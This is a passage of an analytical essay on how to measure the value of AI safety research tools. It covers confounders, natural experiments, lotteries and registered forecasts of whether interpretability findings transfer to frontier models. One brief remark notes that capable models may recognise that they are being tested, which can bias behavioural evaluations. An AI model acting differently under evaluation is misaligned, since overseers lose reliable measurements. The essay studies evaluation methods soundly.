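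An easier approach would be to add a question to an existing assignment, asking who proposed each safeguard in use, when they proposed it, and which papers or tools the proposal mentioned. METR's position at Anthropic looks best suited to this because it has the broadest access, though the answers would cover only one company.

### Easy problems and misleading totals

Better records would not remove confounders, which are factors that affect both which research gets done and how well it turns out. The most important one is probably the difficulty of the problem. People tend to build tools for problems where they already know how to measure success, so tooling-driven projects will include more of the easier problems. A simple count of successes therefore makes tooling-driven research look better than it is.

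Here is an invented example with 100 projects of each kind:

| | Successes on easy problems | Successes on hard problems | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling-driven | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 |
| Problem-driven | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 |

Tooling-driven research has more successes overall, 42 to 24, although its success rate is lower on both easy and hard problems. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because 80 of the tooling-driven projects address easy problems, compared with only 20 of the problem-driven ones. If each group had addressed 50 easy and 50 hard problems with its success rates unchanged, tooling-driven research would have had 30 successes and problem-driven research 37.5.

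The totals also treat every success as equally valuable. If solving a hard problem does as much good as solving five easy ones, the values are:

Tooling-driven: 40 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 50

Problem-driven: 12 × 1 + 12 × 5 = 72

If a hard success is worth v easy ones, the totals 40 + 2v and 12 + 12v are equal when v is 2.8, and the order reverses above that. Nobody has measured v. Critics who think most of the danger lies in the hard problems would choose a value much higher than 2.8, while defenders who expect many modest safeguards to add up might choose a lower one.

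Even the reversed totals don't prove that the tooling-driven researchers should have done something else. If they had taken on the problem-driven group's mix of 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones with their own success rates, they would have solved ten easy problems and eight hard ones, for a value of 10 + 40 = 50, the same as before. Switching would have helped only if it had also raised their success rates, and the problem-driven group's higher rates may be due as much to more experienced people as to a better way of choosing questions.

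To correct for difficulty, auditors need the logged reason for choosing each problem and ratings of its difficulty and value from before the work began. Solved problems tend to look easy afterwards. If raters in the example reclassified all 14 hard successes as easy, the values would go back to 42 and 24. The ratings should also predate the tool's release, because a good tool can make a hard problem easy. An auditor who then compared the project only with other easy problems would miss the tool's main benefit.

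### Toolmakers who work with the adopters

People who build a tool sometimes go on to work at the companies that adopt it, so their skill and enthusiasm can cause both the tool and its adoption. An auditor who sees only the tool's release and later use will give the tool too much credit, which biases the comparison in favor of tooling-driven research.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI could bias the evidence towards tools whose makers have access to a lab, even though its researchers aren't joining OpenAI's staff. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse models with its own platform, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI later credits the platform in a system card with finding a fault, that will be partly because Goodfire's researchers were there to use it. An equally good tool from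 a student with no contacts at OpenAI might never be tried.

Sometimes, though, the movement of people is part of a tool's effect. If a company hires someone because of a tool they built, the tool influenced the company through that hire, and an auditor who excluded it would give the tool too little credit. Employment histories and the name of whoever proposed each method would help auditors distinguish these cases from distortions. An auditor could also check whether companies that never hired the toolmakers adopted the method. OpenAI's rules for its assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a system card could similarly disclose when the person who proposed a method had helped build the tool behind it.

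### Better models

Newer models can make old ideas look better. For example, a natural language autoencoder's descriptions may improve only because the underlying model writes better.

Suppose a tool for detecting lies catches 60% of a 2024 model's lies and 80% of a 2026 model's. Over the same period, the baseline, which is asking another language model to read the conversation, improves from 55% to 82%. Although the tool now catches a larger share of lies, it has gone from five percentage points ahead of the baseline to two behind.

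This bias favours recent research of either kind. It probably helps tooling-driven research more, because researchers quickly adapt tool collections to new models, while problem-driven theory may not involve a model. Tests of behaviour can have the opposite bias, because a more capable model may recognise that it is being tested. To separate a method's improvement from the model's, researchers need to run the old method, the new method and the baseline on the same model and publish all three results. Kramár and colleagues' study of probes for Gemini already includes the baseline.

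The choice of starting period also matters. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. An auditor who compares safety methods before and after a tool's release could likewise overestimate the tool's effect if the field had been stagnating for unrelated reasons.

### Methods that a company would have found anyway

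A company may adopt a published method that its own staff, or another research group, would soon have invented. In that case the research deserves credit only for the time it saved:

credit = benefit per month × months gained

Suppose a safeguard provides two units of benefit a month for two years, or 48 units in total. If the company would have developed it three months later without the outside research, the research added only six units. Auditors who credit the research with all 48 overstate its payoff.

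An idea is most likely to have substitutes when several groups think of it at about the same time, as more than one group did with natural language autoencoders. Shared tools let many researchers take the same next step, so ignoring substitution probably overstates the value of tooling-driven research more than that of problem-driven research. Problem-driven research has substitutes too. For example, if a frontier model starts remarking that it is being tested, its developer would probably notice the problem without a paper.

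Faster research inside companies would make the overstatement worse. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to model capabilities, and nobody has shown that safety research has sped up as much. If safety research had sped up that much, a company that once needed six months to reinvent a method might need three, and the same outside paper would deserve half as much credit.

System cards could reduce this uncertainty by citing the origin of each method and the date the company first considered it. Internal proposals that predate the outside paper would be even better evidence, especially if they list the alternatives. A citation alone shows that the company knew about the paper, but not how long it would have taken to develop the method without it.

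### Benefits that appear late or outside the papers

Research also trains the people who do it. Suppose 100 students use a free tool to write 100 papers that nobody applies, and five of the students later build safeguards at AI companies. An auditor who checked only whether the papers were applied would record no successes. Leaving out this training understates the benefit of both kinds of research, but probably more so for tooling-driven research, because ready-made tools and courses such as ARENA let beginners start sooner.

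Only the additional training counts towards the payoff. If five people trained with a tool and three would have reached the same jobs by another route, the tool deserves credit for two. Some trainees may use what they learned to make models more capable, which could offset some of the benefit. Training programmes could record the later careers of everyone they admit and of applicants who narrowly missed a place. The near-miss applicants' careers would give a rough idea of what those admitted would have done without the training.

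Useful research may also need more time to reach practice than a short audit allows. Such an audit makes slow work look worse, which probably disadvantages problem-driven research more. Marks and colleagues, for example, had to train their own model first, whereas someone with a downloaded tool can often begin the experiment at once. But a short audit can instead disadvantage tooling-driven research if a new tool has just led to a burst of papers, because those papers will lower the average age of tooling-driven work.

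Publication adds another delay. The likely cause of Opus 4.6's language switching became public three months after the system card, and some uses of the tools may remain secret for much longer.

Companies could record when they first tried each method and when they adopted it. Auditors could then compare findings at the same age, for example by counting how many were in use two years after publication.

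## Natural experiments with the arrival of a new tool

Researchers choose their own tools, which is the main reason that skill, enthusiasm and the difficulty of a problem confound comparisons. These factors matter much less when an outside event determines who gets a tool and when. Economists call such an event a natural experiment and have found several in the history of research. In one, collections of cells moved to a public repository because of a funding squeeze. In another, a patent holder relaxed its terms, and in a third, a student made a games console accessory work with ordinary computers. The same method would work for AI safety, although suitable events are harder to find there.

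### Difference in differences

The usual method compares a group that the tool reached with a similar group that it didn't, before and after it arrived:

effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

E₀ and E₁ are the exposed group's average outcomes before and after the tool arrives, and U₀ and U₁ are the same averages for the unexposed group. The exposed group's change, E₁ − E₀, includes the tool's effect and the effects of everything else that changed over the period. The unexposed group's change, U₁ − U₀, includes only those other effects, so subtracting it should leave the tool's effect.

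Suppose a new tool makes topic A easier to study, and papers on A rise from 10 to 25 a quarter. Papers on topic B, which has no new tool, rise from 8 to 14. The tool's estimated effect is (25 − 10) − (14 − 8) = 9 papers a quarter. Without the comparison to B, the estimate would be 15.

The estimate assumes that the two topics would have moved in parallel without the tool. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can check whether they moved in parallel for several years before the tool arrived. The analyst also has to decide whether "parallel" means gaining the same number of papers or growing by the same percentage. Topic B gained six papers, which was 75% growth. If topic A had also grown by 75% without the tool, it would have reached 17.5 papers, and the tool's estimated effect would be 7.5 papers. The choice matters a lot in a field growing as fast as AI safety.

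The tool must also not affect the unexposed group. Suppose three of A's new papers each quarter came from people who would otherwise have written about B. Without the tool, both topics would have risen by nine papers, B to 17 and A to 19, so the true effect on A is six. The formula gives nine because it counts each of the three moves twice, once as a gain for A and once as a loss for B. This is a serious problem for studies of tooling-driven research because critics complain that tools pull people away from other topics.

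### Cheaper access brought in newcomers

Biologists often need the cells or microbes from an earlier study before they can build on it. Biological resource centres check, store and distribute these materials. Important materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so a high citation count for the associated articles doesn't show that the centre helped. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying three collections that moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. Two had lost funding at their home institutions, and the third moved when the scientist who ran it changed jobs.

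They compared 108 articles about materials in those collections with 108 similar articles, mostly on closely related subjects in the same journals. Citations rose by between 57% and 135% after the move, depending on the statistical model. One model also estimated that articles about the transferred materials would have got 112% more citations than the others even without the move, and that the move raised their citations by a further 70% or more. An analyst who compared the two groups only after the move would have attributed both differences to the centre.

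Furman and Stern found no clear upward trend in the nine years before the transfers. They also checked whether scientists had merely switched from one material to another, and found that citations to related articles by the same authors rose too. The result is convincing, but a centre verifies materials as well as distributing them. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the gain was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones, which suggests that verification mattered.

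Licences can restrict access to a tool as effectively as a missing repository. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and imposed strict terms on academics. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these terms. Researchers who had needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year could now fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The terms for mice made by other methods stayed the same.

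*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used those other mice as the comparison group. Scientists who used a mouse normally cited the article describing its creation. The American Economic Association puts the number of mice at 2,171, and the agreements affected about a tenth of the sample. Research on the affected mice increased, and most of the new citations came from scientists or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. Their papers also had many more keywords that were new to work on that mouse. Scientists had not expected the timing or scope of the agreements, so this is good evidence that a cheaper tool can widen research. However, a keyword that is new for one mouse may be routine in the rest of biology.

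Stern and Murray studied the opposite change, using 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. After the patents were granted, citations to these papers fell by 9–17% compared with unpatented papers from the same journals.

The closest precedent in computing is Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox games console that went on sale in November 2010. Within about a week, a student had written software that let other devices use it. Kinect cost $150, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for earlier 3D cameras, and it automated much of the programming that motion-sensing research had required. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed engineers and computer scientists from four years before the launch to four years after. They matched each exposed group with researchers whose earlier output, number of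 co-authors and range of topics were similar.

The yearly output of newcomers to motion sensing rose from 1.068 papers each to 1.676, while their matched group's fell from 1.086 to 1.022:

(1.676 − 1.068) − (1.022 − 1.086) = 0.672

That is 63% of the newcomers' starting level. The full model, which also adjusts for career stage and fixed differences between researchers, gives 65% for newcomers and only 9% for researchers who already worked on motion sensing.

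I trust the 9% figure more. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers if they began publishing on motion sensing after the launch, so every newcomer had at least one later paper by definition. The newcomers' output rose even when the researchers excluded papers on motion sensing, which deals with that problem. But people may also be unusually energetic when they enter a new field, and the exclusion doesn't correct for that. An AI safety study that compared people who downloaded a tool with people who didn't would have the same weakness.

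Kinect also seems to have broadened what people worked on. The newcomers went from averaging 2.75 topics a year to 3.91, while their matched group stayed at about 2.7. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that the cheaper technology brought in specialists from other fields, who collaborated with researchers with broader knowledge.

### How a middling discovery can narrow the search

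A tool's early results can have the opposite effect from cheaper access. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when everyone learns how good one option is. Players choose twice among projects with a low, medium or high payoff, and everyone sees the first round's results before the second. Several players can choose the same project and each receive its full payoff, much as several laboratories can publish follow-ups to one finding.

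One of their examples has five players and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of paying 0, a 10% chance of paying 6 and a 20% chance of paying 15. If the players know nothing else, they spread out and try all five. Each player can expect 3.6 in the first round and about 11.0 in the second, when everyone moves to the best project found, for a total of about 14.6.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project pays 6. Choosing it twice gives a player 12. A player who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round. In the second, that player has a 20% chance of having found a 15 and can otherwise fall back on the 6:

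3.6 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.4

Since 12 is more than 11.4, everyone chooses the known project and nobody finds one worth 15. Each player ends up with 2.6 less than if they had known nothing. Each is acting sensibly, but an explorer bears the whole loss from a failed search and shares any success with everyone else. With these odds, the information does harm only if the known project yields between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, exploring is still worthwhile for an individual, and above it, the known project is better for the group too.

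People behaved much as the model predicts. Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 participants, in groups of five, search five mountains for hidden gems over 720 rounds. Revealing a medium-value gem at the start lowered a group's earnings by about 5% compared with revealing nothing. In rounds that contained a top-value gem, it lowered the chance of finding one by 56%. Revealing a low-value gem made no significant difference. The effect of revealing a medium-value gem weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

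In genetics, for example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely. They found its cause in 1991, eight years earlier, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

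Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for this pattern across thousands of diseases, comparing those whose best genetic lead before 2000 was of medium value with those that had only weak leads. In a simple comparison, a medium lead made a breakthrough 11 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 1.7 years. Their headline estimates are larger, at 16 points and 2.8 years.

Medium leads don't occur at random, so the researchers also used differences in how convenient genes are to study. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if laboratory mice have a version of it, and such genes appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, many of these convenient genes happen to be medium leads (seven of 27 for Tangier disease), while for others few are (two of 23 for Gardner syndrome). That share works somewhat like a lottery that decides which diseases get a tempting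 early lead. This precedent is also the closest to the streetlight argument, because a convenient tool, the mouse, determined where scientists looked first.

Chance may not entirely determine which diseases have many medium leads, because some of those diseases may have no single strong cause. But the delay remained when the researchers kept only diseases for which somebody had found a strong link by 2019. Their measure of value is harder to defend, because it depends partly on how many sources support a link, so a neglected gene can't count as a breakthrough however important it is. We therefore have better evidence that the effect exists, from the laboratory experiment, than of how large it is, from the genetic data.

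Kinect and the mouse agreements made many projects cheaper without showing which would succeed, whereas knowing that one project has a medium payoff makes it more attractive than the rest. A release such as Gemma Scope could have both effects. Newcomers can use it to study almost anything a Gemma model does, but the tutorials and earlier successes all point them towards sparse autoencoders.

Competition might limit the narrowing. In genetics, the effect was absent among the diseases that attracted the most scientists, and interpretability is the most crowded area of AI safety. But the model assumes that latecomers still get most of the credit, and Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as the first. If AI safety is similar, researchers lose little credit by joining a crowded area. A study of a tool's release should therefore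 measure both how many new people and questions the tool brought in and whether use of other methods declined.

### Candidate events in AI safety

A useful natural experiment needs an event that reaches some researchers but not similar ones, comes at a time they couldn't predict, and affects something measurable. Four recent events meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Event | Who was exposed | Surprise | Possible outcome to measure |
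|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | People already studying the internals of Gemma models | Partial | Topics and methods of their later papers |
| Capable open-weight reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1 (early 2025) | Almost everyone | High | Papers on models' written reasoning |
| Open auditing tools, such as Anthropic's Petri (2025) | Anyone with access to a model | Partial | Faults that developers confirm |
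| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models (12 June to 1 July 2026) | Projects that relied on them | High | Usage logs, code changes and delays |

Nobody appears to have published a difference-in-differences study of any of these events.

The Gemma collections are the most promising natural experiment. An analyst could compare people who had published on the internals of Gemma models with those who had published on Llama or Qwen. Some of the second group will switch to Gemma because of the collection, so the analyst should keep everyone in the group they belonged to before the release. Switching would then make the estimated effect too small, but it wouldn't create an effect where none existed.

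Gemma Scope 2 is the better of the two collections for this purpose. Google released the first within weeks of the Gemma 2 models it covers, so an analyst would struggle to separate the tool's effect from that of the models. Gemma 3 had been available for about nine months when Gemma Scope 2 appeared, and a full year of later papers will soon exist. However, Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders earlier in 2025 could have reduced interest just before the release. The comparison group also had some tools of its own, since transcoders were available for Qwen 3.

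DeepSeek's R1 was a bigger surprise, but anyone could download it on the same day, so there was no unexposed group. An analyst could compare laboratories with enough hardware to run the full model against laboratories without it. But the better-equipped ones probably differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek also released smaller versions that needed much less hardware.

Petri uses one AI model to question another and look for misbehaviour. A study of its effect could count the reported faults that developers confirm are real, which is an unusually relevant outcome. But people choose whether to use Petri, as they did with Kinect, and those who do may already be better at finding faults.

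The withdrawal is the only one of the four in which researchers lost access. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Safety researchers had no say in the timing, which makes the event attractive as a natural experiment. But it lasted only 19 days, and most people can put a project aside for that long without changing its topic, so publication counts would probably show no effect. Public code repositories and Anthropic's usage logs could show whether researchers waited, moved to another company's model or turned to open-weight ones. This would reveal how much projects depended on particular models, but little about how tools affect which questions researchers choose.

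### Drawing lots for access

A funder could run a lottery instead of looking for a natural experiment. Computing credits suit a lottery because programmes often have more applicants than money, and applicants who lose can't download the credits elsewhere. Before the draw, each applicant would describe the project they planned to do with the credits and the one they would do without them. The losers' later work would show what people actually did without the credits, a counterfactual that auditors otherwise have to guess.

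The number of applicants needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in each group. If 20% of losers and 30% of winners went on to study a model's internals, the funder would need about 290 people in each group, or 580 in total. If the winners' share were 40%, about 80 in each group would be enough.

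Colleagues share tools and ideas, so the funder should draw lots among laboratories instead of individuals. People in the same laboratory also tend to make similar choices, so each additional member provides less information. With five applicants per laboratory and a correlation of 0.2 between their choices, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,040 people in roughly 210 laboratories. That is a lot for AI safety, so several funders might have to pool their programmes. A year of follow-up should be enough to see what people worked on, but finished papers could take two years.

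Early access to a tool is harder to test. Suppose that 60% of the lottery winners use the tool and 30% of the losers get it some other way. If using the tool had an effect of ten percentage points, the difference between winners and losers would be only three points, and detecting it would require a sample about 11 times as large. The losers would also receive the tool eventually, so the lottery could measure only the effect of getting it earlier.

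A lottery could also test the streetlight effect directly. The funder could give all winners the same tool but show a random half of them a moderately successful result already obtained with it. If that half then tried fewer methods than the others, seeing the result would have narrowed their search.

### From topics to safety

Even a perfect estimate of how many papers a tool adds to a topic would not show the tool's net benefit, which also depends on what work those papers replaced. Suppose a tool adds nine papers on topic A, and a paper on topic B does three times as much good as one on A. If six of the nine replaced papers on B and the other three replaced work with no safety value, the net benefit is 9 × 1 − 6 × 3 = −9. If all nine replaced work outside AI safety that had no safety value, the net benefit is +9.

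The precedents also stop short of measuring benefit directly. Furman and Stern counted citations, Murray and colleagues also counted newcomers and keywords, and Furman and Teodoridis measured research output and variety. Hoelzemann and colleagues came closest, showing that genes in their higher categories had more clinical citations, patents and approved drugs, so a breakthrough on their scale has some connection to medicine.

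In AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be a company using a finding, but that may happen too rarely for a lottery to show whether the tool had an effect. If access to a tool doubled the share of researchers whose work a company adopts, from 2% to 4%, the funder would need about 1,140 people in each group and several years of follow-up to detect the difference.

A common test would need fewer people. After a year, winners and losers who had worked on the same kind of problem, such as detecting deception, could submit their best method. Judges who didn't know which group a method came from would run it against the baseline on a model neither group had used. Every method would get a score, even if no company had noticed it. Researchers who had moved to another problem would need a different measure, and leaving them out could hide the diversion critics worry about.

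## Predictions registered in advance about transfer

Forecasting takes far fewer resources than a lottery for access to a tool. People write down what they expect an experiment to show, with a probability, before anyone runs it. Such forecasts suit questions about *transfer*, meaning whether a finding from the models a tool supports also holds and is useful on frontier models. The safety value of outside research on open-weight models depends heavily on transfer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, calls it uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models will transfer to frontier systems.

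Researchers often predict transfer informally. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested models with between 25 million and 8 billion parameters, without access to the internals of frontier models. Because its results were consistent across sizes, it suggested that the general findings would hold for larger models. That may be right, but the prediction doesn't specify a model, test or date, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

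### What a usable forecast contains

People who know a result tend to feel they expected it all along, which is called hindsight bias. After a method developed on Gemma is tried on a frontier model, defenders of tooling-driven research can say that a success was predictable, and critics can say the same of a failure. A dated forecast records what each side believed beforehand. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse probes were informative partly because the team had expected the opposite.

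DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argued for collecting forecasts routinely in social science. Forecasts show how far a result changed expert opinion. They can also make a null result, which journals rarely publish, more interesting if experts expected a large effect. A record of past forecasts also shows whose judgement to trust. In one of their examples, a team has a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but can test only three, so it relies on its most accurate forecasters to weed out the weakest. The three economists also built a platform where, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes and other people predict the results.

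A forecast about transfer needs more detail than most, because "it works on a frontier model" could mean many things. Here is an invented example:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | A probe trained on 10,000 labelled prompts detects harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks (text meant to talk a model out of refusing), as it does on open-weight models |
| Target model | The most capable model that OpenAI has on general release on 1 March 2027 |
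| Baseline | OpenAI's cheapest model on release that day, which reads the same prompts and judges whether each is harmful |
| Success | On 5,000 new prompts, with each method wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, the probe misses fewer harmful requests than the baseline |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Judges | Two named outside assessors with access to the model's activations, neither of whom has worked on probes |
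| If nobody runs the test | The organisers declare the forecast void and report how many others were void |
| Probability | 60% |

The rule for choosing the target model stops anyone from picking the easiest one afterwards. The baseline matters because a probe could transfer perfectly and still perform worse than prompting a cheap model. Without the rule for void forecasts, an organiser could quietly drop the tests that nobody ran, which may well be the least promising ones.

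### Casper's ten predictions

Interpretability already has one well-documented case of predictions registered in advance. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May. Casper reviewed his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) and judged that the first three had come true and the other seven had not.

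| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Change the model's behaviour using hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
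| Use an autoencoder to suppress abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
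| Make arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the method | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Casper then scored the paper. For each prediction with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it did the thing and lost p points if it didn't. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of successes minus the number he expected (3 − 3.74). Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

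A different measure, the Brier score, shows how good the forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% has a score of 0.25. Casper's squared errors add up to 0.2226, so his score is about 0.022, which is excellent.

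Whether the forecaster was accurate and whether the paper was disappointing are therefore separate questions. A more pessimistic forecaster who agreed with Casper about the first three predictions but gave each of the other seven a 1% chance would have had an even better Brier score, about 0.004. Against that forecast, the same paper would have scored 0.26 − 0.07 = +0.19, a pleasant surprise.

By Casper's own probabilities, a score of −0.74 is only weak evidence that the paper was a disappointment. If the ten events were independent, there was about a 33% chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would happen. Each of those would have added one point, so a paper that did the three expected things would score −0.74 with no further successes and +0.26 with one. The kinds of results that were missing are stronger evidence, because most were practical uses that would have had to compete with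 other methods. The paper demonstrated no such use, so it reaches no higher than the third rung of the ladder of rigour that Casper later drew up.

One commenter, Zack_M_Davis, asked why the paper's steering experiments didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers hadn't started from a fixed list of edits or compared their edits with a baseline, though he accepted that a fair comparison would be hard. The scores depend heavily on this dispute. If a more generous judge had ruled that the paper found and fixed a harmful behaviour, Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072 and the paper's score would have become +0.26.

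Casper later made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the outcome would depend on how a team divided its work into papers. The team would probably publish any one of the eight successes as its own paper, so a single paper could look like a failure in a year of steady progress. The team member recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date.

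A prediction market had already taken that approach with the original ten accomplishments for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* let people bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of them on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet by 26 May 2025. At one point, traders put the chance at 16%. The market resolved "no" on 2 June, after its creator presumed that it hadn't happened and briefly invited counter-arguments.

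Three of the ten had already happened, so the market's result shows only that researchers achieved between zero and four of the other seven. The record is also limited because the market had 18 traders and no published ruling on each item. A separate question for each of the ten items would have been more useful than one threshold.

### Direct tests of transfer

Forecasts must be scored against results, and several studies have now tested transfer directly. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated a study of what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. In one prompt, the model is given the statement that Google developed the iPhone and must then complete the sentence "iPhone was developed by". The original researchers found that a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, largely determined whether the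 model copied "Google" from the prompt or produced the correct answer, "Apple".

The replication confirmed this pattern in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. Adjusting two heads in GPT-2 Small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. This method mostly did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, although the two tendencies still competed there. The heads were much less specialised, and similar adjustments raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B.

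The same study shows why a forecast should name a baseline and a set of prompts. Rewording the sentence as a question raised GPT-2 Small's share of factual answers to about 50% without any change to its internals. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and many of those product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Adjusting the attention heads worked much less well on most other subjects.

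Larger tests followed in 2026. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried three interpretability tools between 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One was a refusal direction, a steering vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests. The researchers ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to translate the refusal direction, and measured how much of the effect survived:

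recovery = (effect of carried direction − no intervention) / (effect of target's own direction − no intervention)

Recovery is the increase in refusals of harmless requests caused by the carried direction, as a percentage of the increase caused by the model's own direction. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80% with its own direction and refuses 40% with the carried one, recovery is 50%. Across the pairs of models, a map fitted on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised that to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked almost perfectly on a model with 70 billion.

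This is strong evidence that some findings transfer across a wide range of model sizes. It also helps explain earlier failures, because the maps worked only where their fitting data resembled the data the tool had to read. For example, a direction for recognising correct answers transferred badly when the map had been fitted on questions without candidate answers. But carrying a tool into a frontier model requires that model's activations, so outsiders can't run the test themselves. Researchers can also already build a refusal direction in the target model from the same prompts, so carrying one over mainly shows that the two models work alike. The practical gain was greater for recognising correct answers and sentiment, where the carried tools beat anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations.

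A finding can hold on a larger model but be less useful there. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), researchers steered two OLMo models to produce training examples for safety classifiers, then measured whether the text showed the intended behaviour, made sense and was varied. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better than the 32-billion one in eight of 16 configurations and significantly worse in two.

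The closest thing to a registered forecast of transfer is a study of probes by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Washington. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured each probe's error as the chance of ranking a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labelled examples, the error followed a simple law:

E = A × N^(−α)

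N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and A and α are constants fitted to each model family. For one task on the Qwen2.5 family, α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. A second law described how the error falls as researchers add labels. The researchers fitted both laws to the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next larger model before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models already measured.

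Wu and Wei chose the questions and judged the answers themselves, but an error measured as a number leaves little room for interpretation. The larger weakness is that the laws predict only one step up in size, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. A frontier model may also differ in its training.

Tests on much larger models mostly study what the models write. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters plan physical tasks. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but a measure of safe planning that discounts unworkable plans ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Someone who saw only the smaller models could have predicted the larger models' weak safety scores quite well, but would have badly underestimated their ability to plan. The study doesn't show whether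 findings about models' internals transfer over the same range.

### How good are the forecasters?

Social scientists have the longest record of collecting forecasts of research results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 experts to forecast how 15 treatments, such as different payments, would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was fairly accurate and beat 96% of individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or more knowledge of the field were not more accurate.

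*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a similar pattern in 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted treatment effects well but was too high, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Markets can also be too optimistic. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.220 for academics who traded on whether published findings would replicate. A simple statistic calculated from the original studies scored 0.216, and neither was much better than always predicting 50%.

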